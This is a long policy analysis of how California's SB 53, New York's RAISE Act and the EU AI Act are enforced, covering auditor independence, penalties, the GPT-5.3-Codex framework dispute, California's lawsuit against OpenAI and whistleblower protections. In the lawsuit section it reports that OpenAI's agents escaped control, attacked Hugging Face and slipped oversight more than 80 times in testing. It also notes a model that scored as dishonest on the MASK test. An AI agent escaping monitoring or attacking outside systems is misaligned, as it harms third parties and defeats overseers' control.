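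An auditor chosen by the company it audits may be reluctant to criticize that company. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning large consulting fees from Enron, and AI auditors would face a similar temptation to please a rich client. Illinois forbids the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the company still selects and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year. METR refuses payment, but this removes only part of the pressure, because an unpaid evaluator still depends on the company for access and may hesitate to publish findings that would keep it from being invited back.

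Compulsory audits relieve some of this pressure because the company has to let somebody in, but taking the choice of auditor away from the company would relieve more. A state could assign auditors from a registry like the one under AB 1405, change them every few years, and recover the cost from developers. Illinois and New York will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering their laws, so they already have a way to collect the money. An assigned auditor might know the company less well at first. The company would also lose some control over who sees its secrets, but it could keep the security precautions that the Illinois act allows now.

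## Penalties and who can enforce the laws

An auditor can report that a company broke its own rules but can't punish it. All three laws leave punishment to public authorities, none of which appears to have imposed a penalty by early December 2026. California has been able to enforce its law for eleven months, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August, and New York's law is not yet in force.

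### Maximum penalties

| | California | New York, from January 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act | Attorney General only | Attorney General; DFS office for disclosure statements | European Commission |
| For what | Missing or inadequate documents, prohibited false statements, unreported incidents, breaches of the company's own framework | Failures to report and inaccurate information, among others | Breaches of the duties on general-purpose models, withholding information, refusing access to a model, ignoring an order |
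| Maximum | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations; $1,000 a day over disclosure statements | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Developers with less than $500 million in revenue | No penalty | No penalty | Same maximum |

The EU figures come from Article 101 of the AI Act, which allows fines only for intentional or negligent breaches. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. SB 53 lets California's Attorney General sue only for money.

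A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue, or about 17 hours' worth, for a company at the $500 million threshold. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, it is about 0.003%, or about 17 minutes' worth. The Commission could fine the larger company up to $900 million. California would have to penalize 900 separate violations at the maximum to reach the same total.

The number of violations matters more than the penalty for each one, and SB 53 doesn't explain how to count them. If a company published no framework for a year, the Attorney General might argue for 365 violations and the company for one. The company would probably have the better argument, because legislators who want daily penalties usually write them into the law. DWT notes that New York did so for its disclosure statements. Under the 1986 chemical law, a factory that filed its release form a year late could face penalties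 of $25,000 a day, or about $9 million. A frontier developer that published its framework a year late might face about $1 million if the delay counted as one violation.

One decision can still break several rules. Company A, in the earlier example, promised a laboratory trial before each release. If it skipped the trial and then wrote in its transparency report that it had followed its framework, it would have committed two violations, breaking the framework and making a false statement, and could be fined up to $2 million in California. If it did this for four models in a year, it would have committed eight violations, and California's maximum would be $8 million. New York's maximum would be $22 million, with up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each of the other seven.

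Gallagher, of the watchdog group the Midas Project, argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a $1 million fine does little to deter a company like OpenAI, which was valued at $730 billion. That is hard to dispute if the fine is the only consequence, but a lawsuit also brings bad publicity and lets the state demand internal documents. Anthropic, which has filed to sell shares to the public, would also have to tell investors about any serious legal case against it. These consequences may worry executives more than the fine, but they arise only if the Attorney General decides to sue.

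### False statements and broken promises

SB 53 prohibits every frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The ban is not limited to the documents the law requires, so it seems to cover blog posts, interviews and answers to journalists.

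The ban does not apply to a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose an executive announces that a new model can't help a novice make a pathogen. If a well-run trial had supported the claim and a later one contradicted it, the exception would protect the company. An executive who sincerely believed the claim but had never looked at the test results would probably fail the reasonableness condition. The exception is sensible within limits, because much of what a company can tell the public about risk is a forecast, and companies would stop making forecasts if they had to pay whenever an honest one turned out wrong.

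But the exception covers only statements. A large developer that misreads its own framework in good faith, and so leaves out a safeguard, has still breached its duty to follow the framework. Its good faith might at most reduce the penalty, which depends on how severe the violation was.

This duty makes a developer's published promises enforceable. Gallagher describes how xAI published a framework in August 2025 under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI answered that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. At the time, critics could do little except complain. If a large developer did the same with a frontier model today, California's Attorney General could take it to court. A threshold of 50% would be much easier to enforce there than a promise to take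 honesty seriously.

A company can still withdraw a promise before keeping it becomes inconvenient. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment in its voluntary policy to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. SB 53 would have allowed the same change to a binding framework, as long as the company published and justified the change.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of these rules came five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. The Midas Project alleged that the company had released the model without safeguards that its own framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

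The allegation depends on one sentence in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out how the company handles severe risks. The framework requires a "misalignment" safeguards report for any model with "High" or "Critical" capabilities in any of the fields that OpenAI tracks. The report explains what would stop the model from causing severe harm on its own, and how well those measures work. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this was enough to trigger the requirement, and that OpenAI had not met it.

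OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, the company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when high hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was confident it complied with SB 53.

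The Midas Project seems to have the better reading, although OpenAI's has some support in the text. The disputed sentence is in a table of risks that OpenAI was still researching, in the row for long-range autonomy, under the heading "Potential response". But the sentence itself contains no condition about autonomy. Another table in the framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims a company might make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough. This suggests that OpenAI should have made this claim in a safeguards report, where its safety advisers could test it, instead of treating it as a reason not to write one.

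The evidence that the model lacked autonomy was also weak. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also reports that CAISI, a US government testing centre, found the model was still producing new results on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of analysis. This makes OpenAI's conclusion harder to take on trust, though it does not prove the model could run an attack without human direction. The company also admitted that its monitoring of internal use, which checked the model's work only afterwards, would not have been adequate for the kind of report in dispute.

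The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI wrote the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Ten months later, no official appears to have publicly ruled on who was right.

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment during large-scale internal use, the same kind of safeguards at issue in February. The July attack involved different models, so it does not prove that OpenAI broke its framework in February, but it does show why a safeguards report on internal use would have been useful.

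The Midas Project made a similar complaint about Google, which promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". On 12 February Google released an updated version of Gemini 3 Deep Think that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the group that the update ran on the older model, so its existing evaluations applied, and then added that it had done further tests. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. The group suspects that Deep Think was already running on the new model. California's Attorney General could demand the records that would settle this, but the group can only ask Google for them.

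### California sues OpenAI

Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September. At the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena for information, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments but, in the weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. No court has yet ruled on these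 allegations. In its August report on the incident, OpenAI said that it was isolating its tests better and adding monitoring, and that the attack had not affected its customers' data.

Bonta brought the case under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights a whole community shares. The complaint's caption does not cite SB 53. The older laws have practical advantages. Cal OES had already decided that the July attack was not a reportable incident, so a claim that OpenAI failed to report it would have been difficult. Under the older laws, a court can also order a company to change its practices, whereas SB 53 provides only for penalties. The Unfair Competition Law doesn't require the state to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone.

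Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta wants court orders, repayment of improperly obtained money, the surrender of any profits, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. That penalty is much smaller than SB 53's $1 million, but the total again depends on how the court counts violations. OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted each occasion as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would come to about $400,000. If it instead counted every misleading message that reached a customer, the total could be far larger. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250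 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

The lawsuit also informed the public that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of more than 80 incidents, according to the complaint. People learned the larger number because the Attorney General had the power to demand an answer and chose to publish it. None of SB 53's reporting duties had made that figure public.

Even the Attorney General has had trouble getting information. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with published material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The European Commission has stronger powers on paper because it can fine a developer for supplying incomplete or misleading information. Its AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their incidents, but the Commission does not appear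 to have opened a case that could lead to a fine.

Federal officials may also act under general consumer law. Duball noted reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers (*OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

### Should the public be able to sue?

None of the three laws lets a member of the public sue a developer for breaking it. Under the 1986 chemical law, a resident can sue a factory that never filed its release form. If an AI company published no framework, a California resident could only write to the Attorney General, who would not have to reply.

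California's Unfair Competition Law offers a narrow way around this. In November 2026 four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, drew up a complaint against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies know they can't reliably control their systems and asks a court to intervene. Private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property, and they can seek court orders but not penalties. California courts have sometimes let them base such suits on breaches of statutes that give the public no right to sue. SB 53 reserves its own penalties for the Attorney General but leaves other legal remedies intact, so a private group might be able to base a suit on a breach of it, though no court seems to have decided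 whether it can.

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is a good argument for allowing private suits. It was about how to interpret one sentence in a public document, which a judge could have done without seeing any secrets, but it is still unresolved. An Attorney General has many other cases and limited staff, and may hesitate to sue a large local employer. Bonta's office has tried to build its expertise. Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025), in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, reported that the office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". But a later Attorney General could have other priorities, and a private right to sue would still be available.

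Opponents of private suits usually cite Proposition 65. Its private enforcers have done some good. In 2006, for instance, a settlement involving the state and an environmental group set limits on lead in jewellery. But many cases concern tiny exposures, and businesses often settle because a defence would cost more. The Attorney General's yearly summaries have shown that most of the money from private settlements goes to lawyers' fees and costs. In the best-known case, a private group sued coffee sellers in 2010 over acrylamide, a chemical that forms when beans are roasted. A judge ruled in 2018 that the sellers had to warn their customers, but state regulators exempted coffee the next year because they had concluded that drinking it posed no significant cancer risk.

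The Unfair Competition Law has a similar history. In the early 2000s, lawyers used it to demand settlements from thousands of garages and restaurants over minor breaches. Voters responded in 2004 by requiring private plaintiffs to have suffered a loss.

AI developers are less vulnerable to this tactic than garages are. The state laws cover only a few companies, all with excellent lawyers, and a company with $500 million in revenue can afford to fight a weak case rather than settle. The more serious worry is that private suits could make the documents vaguer. SB 53's duty to comply already gives companies a reason to be vague, and they would have a stronger one if thousands of potential plaintiffs could sue over any sentence in a framework. Lawsuits could also force companies to hand over details of security flaws, although judges can keep such evidence confidential.

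California could adopt a compromise modeled on the 1986 law, which lets citizens sue over missing documents. Anyone could sue, after giving 60 days' notice, if a company failed to publish a framework or transparency report or to explain a redaction. Courts could decide such cases quickly, and careful wording would not help a company avoid them. To discourage opportunists, the state could pay successful plaintiffs' reasonable costs but give them no share of the penalty.

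Disputes about whether a company followed its framework could stay with the Attorney General because they need more judgment. But the law could require his office to answer a detailed public complaint in writing within a few months. That requirement would have produced an official interpretation of OpenAI's disputed sentence by the summer, perhaps before the attack on Hugging Face.

### The federal challenge

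California and New York can enforce their laws only if the laws survive federal opposition. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force in the Department of Justice to sue states over their AI laws. It also required the Department of Commerce to identify state laws that the department considered too burdensome, including any that violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech by making developers disclose information.

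An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. The administration needs a court ruling, an act of Congress, or an agency that Congress has already authorized to override the states. The order asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. The FCC had already raised the possibility of overriding state AI laws in September 2025. The attorneys general of California and 23 other states objected, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). Their objection seems strong, since Congress has never given the FCC general authority over AI models.

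Congress can override the state laws but does not appear to have done so. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations that, DWT notes, would override state laws regulating "AI development", a description that fits SB 53 and the RAISE Act well. Gallagher points out that the recommendations include no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. If Congress adopted them in that form, Americans would lose the state disclosures without federal ones to replace them.

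Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed stricter rules in September 2025. Their bill would require developers to submit advanced models to a federal testing programme and would fine those that refuse at least $1 million a day. Setting the fine by the day would settle how to count violations, which California's law leaves open.

One constitutional argument against the state laws is that they interfere with trade between states. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have inferred from this that a state may not discriminate against other states' businesses or burden their trade excessively. A developer publishes one framework for the whole country, so California and New York are in effect making national rules. But SB 53 treats developers the same wherever they are based, and many of the developers it covers are in California. In 2023 the Supreme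 Court upheld a California law on pork that forced farmers in other states to change how they kept their pigs. Publishing a document that also satisfies New York is much easier than making that kind of change. The argument would be stronger if states began to impose contradictory requirements.

The free speech argument is a greater threat to the laws. xAI has already used it against another California statute, AB 2013, which requires developers to describe their training data. In December 2025 the company asked a federal court to block that law, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). According to PPC Land, xAI also claimed that the law violated the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. The same speech claim could apply to SB 53, but the trade-secret claim would be harder to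 make because SB 53 lets companies redact their secrets.

Courts generally let states require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts if the burden is reasonable. They are much more suspicious when a state makes a company express a view on a disputed subject. In 2023 the federal appeals court that covers California rejected Proposition 65 warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate because regulators and scientists disagreed about whether it caused cancer. A year later, in a case brought by X, the same court ruled that California probably could not make social networks report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism.

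A developer could argue that SB 53 does something similar by requiring developers to describe their approach to catastrophic risk, a subject on which experts disagree. California could answer that the law concerns product safety, not political speech, and lets each company reach its own conclusions. California's argument is probably better, but the ruling on social networks makes the outcome uncertain. If a court struck down one part of SB 53, the rest could survive because the legislature wrote the provisions to stand separately.

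No court appears to have blocked SB 53 or the RAISE Act so far. If California rewrites its law in 2027, it could reduce the legal risk by requiring companies to report standard facts about each test. These would be much easier to defend as factual disclosure than a description of how a company approaches catastrophic risk.

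## Protection and channels for whistleblowers

An Attorney General can sue only after learning that a company broke a rule. When a company uses a model only internally, its own staff may be the only people who know about a violation. If the summary the company sends to Cal OES leaves out the worst test result, only someone who saw the test will notice. The legislature recognised this in SB 53's findings, which call whistleblower protections one of the "key instruments to increase transparency".

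Speaking up can cost employees money. William Saunders, who resigned from an OpenAI safety team in February 2024, described the company's exit agreements to a US Senate hearing that September. According to the San Francisco Public Press, he testified that employees who refused to sign would lose all their equity in OpenAI. Those who signed could not criticise the company or tell anyone about the agreement. OpenAI had dropped the practice in May 2024, after journalists exposed it.

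### Who can report what in California

SB 53's special protection applies only to a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A biologist who tests whether a model can help make a pathogen plainly qualifies. A security engineer who guards model weights probably does too. It is less clear whether the law covers an engineer who trains models and happens to see an alarming test result. It probably doesn't cover a writer in the communications department whose boss says to leave that result out of a report.

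The definition excludes contractors, board members and most ordinary staff. SB 53 also doesn't mention former employees, so it might not have helped Saunders, who spoke out after resigning.

A covered employee can report either of two things, and needs only reasonable cause to believe it, not proof:

- the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, resulting from a catastrophic risk;
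- the developer has broken SB 53's rules on disclosure.

SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger, even if nobody has been hurt and no law has been broken. The whistleblower rules also apply to a frontier developer's smaller models, including those trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, which the rest of SB 53 mostly doesn't cover.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the governor's working group had pointed out that a company could release a model in violation of its own safety policy without breaking any law. SB 53 changed this for large developers by requiring them to follow their published frameworks. The right to report a breach therefore lets an employee who knows that the company skipped a promised test report a violation of the law, without having to estimate how many people the model might kill.

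The employee can report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The Attorney General also runs a whistleblower hotline. Cal OES is not one of these channels, although it receives reports from the companies. An employee who told Cal OES about a breach of the law could rely on the state's general whistleblower law, but an employee who told it about a danger that broke no law might have no protection.

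A large developer must also give covered employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. Each month, it must update the person who made the report on its investigation and any action it has taken. It must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

The updates should make it harder for a company to ignore a complaint, but the company still investigates itself. SB 53 sets no deadline for finishing the investigation and doesn't require the company to tell the state what it found. Anonymity may also be hard to keep in practice. If only three people ran a test, a detailed complaint about it could easily identify who wrote it.

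An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. The employee must show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can issue an order before the trial, such as requiring the company to take the employee back, and must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal, and an employee who wins can recover legal fees.

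These remedies are useful because a lawsuit can take years and an unemployed researcher may not be able to wait. But SB 53's civil penalties don't cover retaliation.

### Officials and managers, but not the public

SB 53's whistleblower rules don't protect an employee who goes to a journalist, publishes a document or speaks at a public meeting. The company could fire that person, and perhaps sue for breach of contract or theft of trade secrets, without violating those rules. The First Amendment is little help because it restrains the government, not private employers.

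The public can't get an employee's report from the government either. Such reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the Attorney General's annual report will only summarise them anonymously. The public might learn more if the Attorney General sued, as it did from his complaint against OpenAI, but he doesn't have to sue or even reply to the employee.

It makes sense to send most reports to officials first, because an employee may misunderstand a result or have a document that would help an attacker. But officials may do nothing, and SB 53 then gives the employee no further channel. In their June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Saunders and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies not to punish people who made risk-related information public after other channels had failed. SB 53 didn't adopt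 this idea, though EU law has a version of it.

### What other Californian workers have

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that an employer is breaking the law and report it to a government or law enforcement agency, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5*, 2024). It also protects employees who testify before a public body holding an inquiry or who refuse to take part in something illegal. An employer who retaliates may have to pay the employee a penalty of up to $10,000, on top of other remedies.

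SB 53 leaves all this in place. The writer in the communications department could therefore refuse to help with a materially misleading report and tell the Attorney General about it, even without being a covered employee. Because SB 53 created new legal duties whose breach any employee can report, it helps many more people than its own whistleblower rules cover.

Section 1102.5, however, doesn't cover a danger that breaks no law, except for unsafe conditions in the employee's own workplace. It also lets employers enforce their rules on trade secrets, whereas SB 53's protection for covered employees has no such exception. An ordinary employee would therefore be safer describing a problem to the Attorney General in general terms than sending the test files. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 reduces this risk. It shields people from trade-secret liability if they disclose a secret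 to an official in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of law, but it doesn't stop the company from firing them.

Most contractors can't use section 1102.5. *Whistleblowers Are Protected*, a notice from the California Labor Commissioner's Office, states that employees are "the protected class of individuals". A worker supplied by a staffing firm may be covered, because the section also applies to a "client employer", a business that gets workers from a labour contractor to do its usual work. But the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit explained in *Morales-Garcia v. Better Produce, Inc* (2023) that this work must take place on the client's premises or worksite. The court found that companies marketing strawberries were not client employers of the people who picked them, because the picking took place on other businesses' farms. A tester who works from home for an AI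 company could be excluded for the same reason. The definition of a worker also leaves out professionals exempt from overtime pay, which may rule out many expert testers even if they work on site.

### Is the protection an illusion?

Critics think SB 53 only appears to protect whistleblowers. The San Francisco Public Press compared it with federal laws for the aviation, car and railway industries and judged it the weakest. Those laws cover contractors as well as employees, and a wider range of hazards. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers and had backed an early draft of the bill, called the narrower definition "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, another early supporter, said that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a particular risk would cause enough damage.

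Part of this criticism is mistaken. The newspaper reported that, apart from predictions of catastrophe and violations of law, employees are protected only once someone has been hurt, and its comparison table lists them as unprotected before harm occurs. The confusion may come from the definition of a critical safety incident, which usually requires harm. That definition helps determine who is a covered employee, but it doesn't limit what a covered employee may report. Rosenberg also overstates the standard of proof. Still, an employee reporting a danger has to connect it to a catastrophic risk as the law narrowly defines it, and a cautious employee might decide not to report.

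The complaint that SB 53 protects too few people is much harder to answer. The working group had recommended protecting contractors and other third parties, but the law leaves out outside testers and auditors, who are among the most likely to discover that a company's published account is wrong. It also makes an employee's protection depend on their responsibilities, which the employer assigns.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He told the newspaper that if too many people had the protection, more of them might use it unfairly against companies. He also said the sponsors took seriously companies' concerns about trade secrets and being "dragged in public or in private". Senator Wiener called the law "a very bold new step" because it protects reports about safety practices that may be legal. The newspaper noted that other industries have had such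 protection for years, but it is new for AI companies in California.

Gandhi's argument would be stronger if SB 53 protected disclosures to the press. Because it protects only reports to officials and people inside the company, covering more workers would expose few secrets to the public or to rivals. Broader coverage could lead to more lawsuits by workers who lost their jobs for other reasons, but the reasonable cause requirement would help companies defeat weak claims.

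CalChamber and two technology trade associations had the opposite complaint. In a letter to the Assembly committee, they argued that SB 53 rewrote whistleblower law for a single industry when existing laws were enough, and that researchers could reasonably disagree about what counted as a "specific and substantial danger". SB 53 does overlap with section 1102.5, but that section mostly protects reports of illegal conduct, and it is legal to build a model with dangerous abilities. The groups also cited the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which mainly protects people who report fraud against shareholders.

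### New York relies on an older law

A 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have protected employees who reported a "substantial risk of critical harm", according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025). The final act has no such protection, as MultiState points out. But according to the New York State Senate's text, the act leaves rights under existing law intact. The most important of these are in section 740 of the state's Labor Law.

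New York Labor Law Section 740 covers more people than SB 53. According to the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* (2025), the law's definition of an employee includes former employees, as well as independent contractors who work for the business as individuals and are not themselves employers. A freelance tester would qualify, but the owner of a testing firm with its own staff would not.

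Law and the Workplace's *New York Department of Labor Issues Required Posting for Expanded Whistleblower Protection* (2022) describes how New York widened its whistleblower law in January 2022. Workers no longer have to prove that their employer broke the law. They need only reasonably believe that it did, or that its conduct poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The danger doesn't have to be catastrophic, so a worker could report an AI model that might kill five people.

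Section 740 protects reports to a supervisor or a public body, which includes legislatures, courts, police and government agencies. Workers must normally make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before they go to a public body. They can skip this step if, for example, they reasonably fear that a supervisor would destroy evidence or there is an imminent and serious danger to the public. The remedies include reinstatement, lost pay and, for malicious retaliation, punitive damages. But a court can make workers pay the employer's legal costs if their case had no basis in law or fact. FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, Labor Law* shows that employers must also post a notice of these rights where staff will see it.

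New York's general whistleblower law is therefore better for most AI workers than California's AI-specific one, though it doesn't require an anonymous internal channel or protect disclosures to the press. A worker would also need a sufficient connection to New York to be covered, so the law may be of little use to someone who works only in San Francisco.

### The EU's conditions for going public

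The EU adopted Directive 2019/1937, its general law on whistleblowers, five years before the AI Act. The directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, such as product safety and data protection. Article 87 of the AI Act extended it to breaches of that Act, with effect from 2 August 2026. Before then, the directive protected someone who reported an AI company only if the problem fell into an area it already covered.

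The directive protects contractors, board members, shareholders, trainees, job applicants, former staff and people who work for a company's suppliers. They need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach. They can report inside the company or go straight to the authorities. If the company then punishes them, it has to prove that it had another, justified reason. They may disclose trade secrets if they have reasonable grounds to think that doing so is necessary to reveal the breach.

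The European Commission's AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025 for people with a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose models. They can write in any official EU language and stay anonymous, and the office can ask them follow-up questions through the tool without learning who they are. A good tip may be more useful there than at Cal OES, because the office can respond by demanding documents or testing the model.

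Article 15 of the directive also protects people who go public, including through the press, in any of these circumstances:

- they reported to the authorities, with or without first reporting inside the company, and nobody took appropriate action in time, which normally means within three months, or six for authorities in justified cases;
- they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage;
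- they have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for instance because someone might destroy the evidence.

California has no equivalent to the EU rule, under which an official who ignores a report can't keep the matter from the public indefinitely. The EU rule also gives the company a reason to deal with the problem while it is still confidential.

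The directive covers breaches of law rather than all dangers, but the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk is broad enough that many dangers would involve a breach. The directive also works through member states' national laws. An employee in Dublin or Paris could go to a local court, but if a Californian used the AI Office's tool and was fired in San Francisco, European courts might be unable to reverse the dismissal.

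### A contractor and a missing test result

Suppose an AI company hires a freelance biologist to test a new model. In the biologist's trial, eight of ten novices complete a dangerous laboratory step with the model's help, compared with two of ten without it. The company then publishes a transparency report that calls the model's help "limited" and leaves out the trial. Each answer below assumes that the biologist works in the place named.

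| Does the law protect the biologist for telling... | California | New York, from January 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| the company? | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| officials? | Probably not | Yes, normally after telling the company | Yes |
| a journalist? | No | No | Yes, if one of the Article 15 conditions applies |

In California, the omission may well be illegal, because the report must summarise the results of the company's risk assessments and must not be materially misleading. But the biologist is not a covered employee and, as a freelancer, is not an employee under section 1102.5 either. The safest choice is probably the Attorney General's hotline, which takes calls from anyone with information about possible violations. Officials must keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review. The hotline does not protect the biologist from retaliation, so the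 company could end the contract if it worked out who had called. A lawyer could advise on how much of the test data to hand over.

A biologist in New York should first write to a supervisor and keep a copy. If the company doesn't correct the report, the biologist could go to the new DFS office or the state's Attorney General, and could sue if the company retaliates.

In the EU, the biologist could go directly to the AI Office. The company may not have broken the AI Act if it left the trial out of a public summary but included it in the full model report it sent to the office. A contractor could not easily find this out, but the directive protects whistleblowers who make an honest mistake on reasonable grounds. If the office did nothing for three months, or six in a justified case, the biologist could tell a journalist. The biologist might be able to do so sooner by arguing that the risk of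 a pathogen was an imminent danger, though a court could later disagree. Either way, the biologist should leave out anything that would help someone repeat the dangerous step.

### Federal proposals and use so far

A proposed federal law could cover the Californian biologist. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with a companion bill in the House. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* explains that it would protect employees and independent contractors working on almost any kind of AI system. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and then sue for reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees. The bill would cover reports of violations of federal law, serious public dangers, and security flaws that could let someone steal AI technology. It would protect reports to regulators, members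 of Congress and supervisors, but not to the press.

Neither chamber appears to have passed the bill by early December 2026. It will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June, combines whistleblower protection with rules on transparency and independent verification. According to Fisher Phillips's *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*, the draft would protect employees and contractors of any employer if they report a violation of federal AI law or regulations. A breach of SB 53 alone would not count, so the biologist's protection would depend on whether federal law also prohibited misleading risk reports.

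No report made through SB 53's channels or the AI Office's tool appears to have become public in 2026. The reports are confidential, so this is little indication of how often people use the channels or the tool. The California Attorney General's first annual report may include the number of reports his office has reviewed, but it won't count complaints that employees made only inside their companies.
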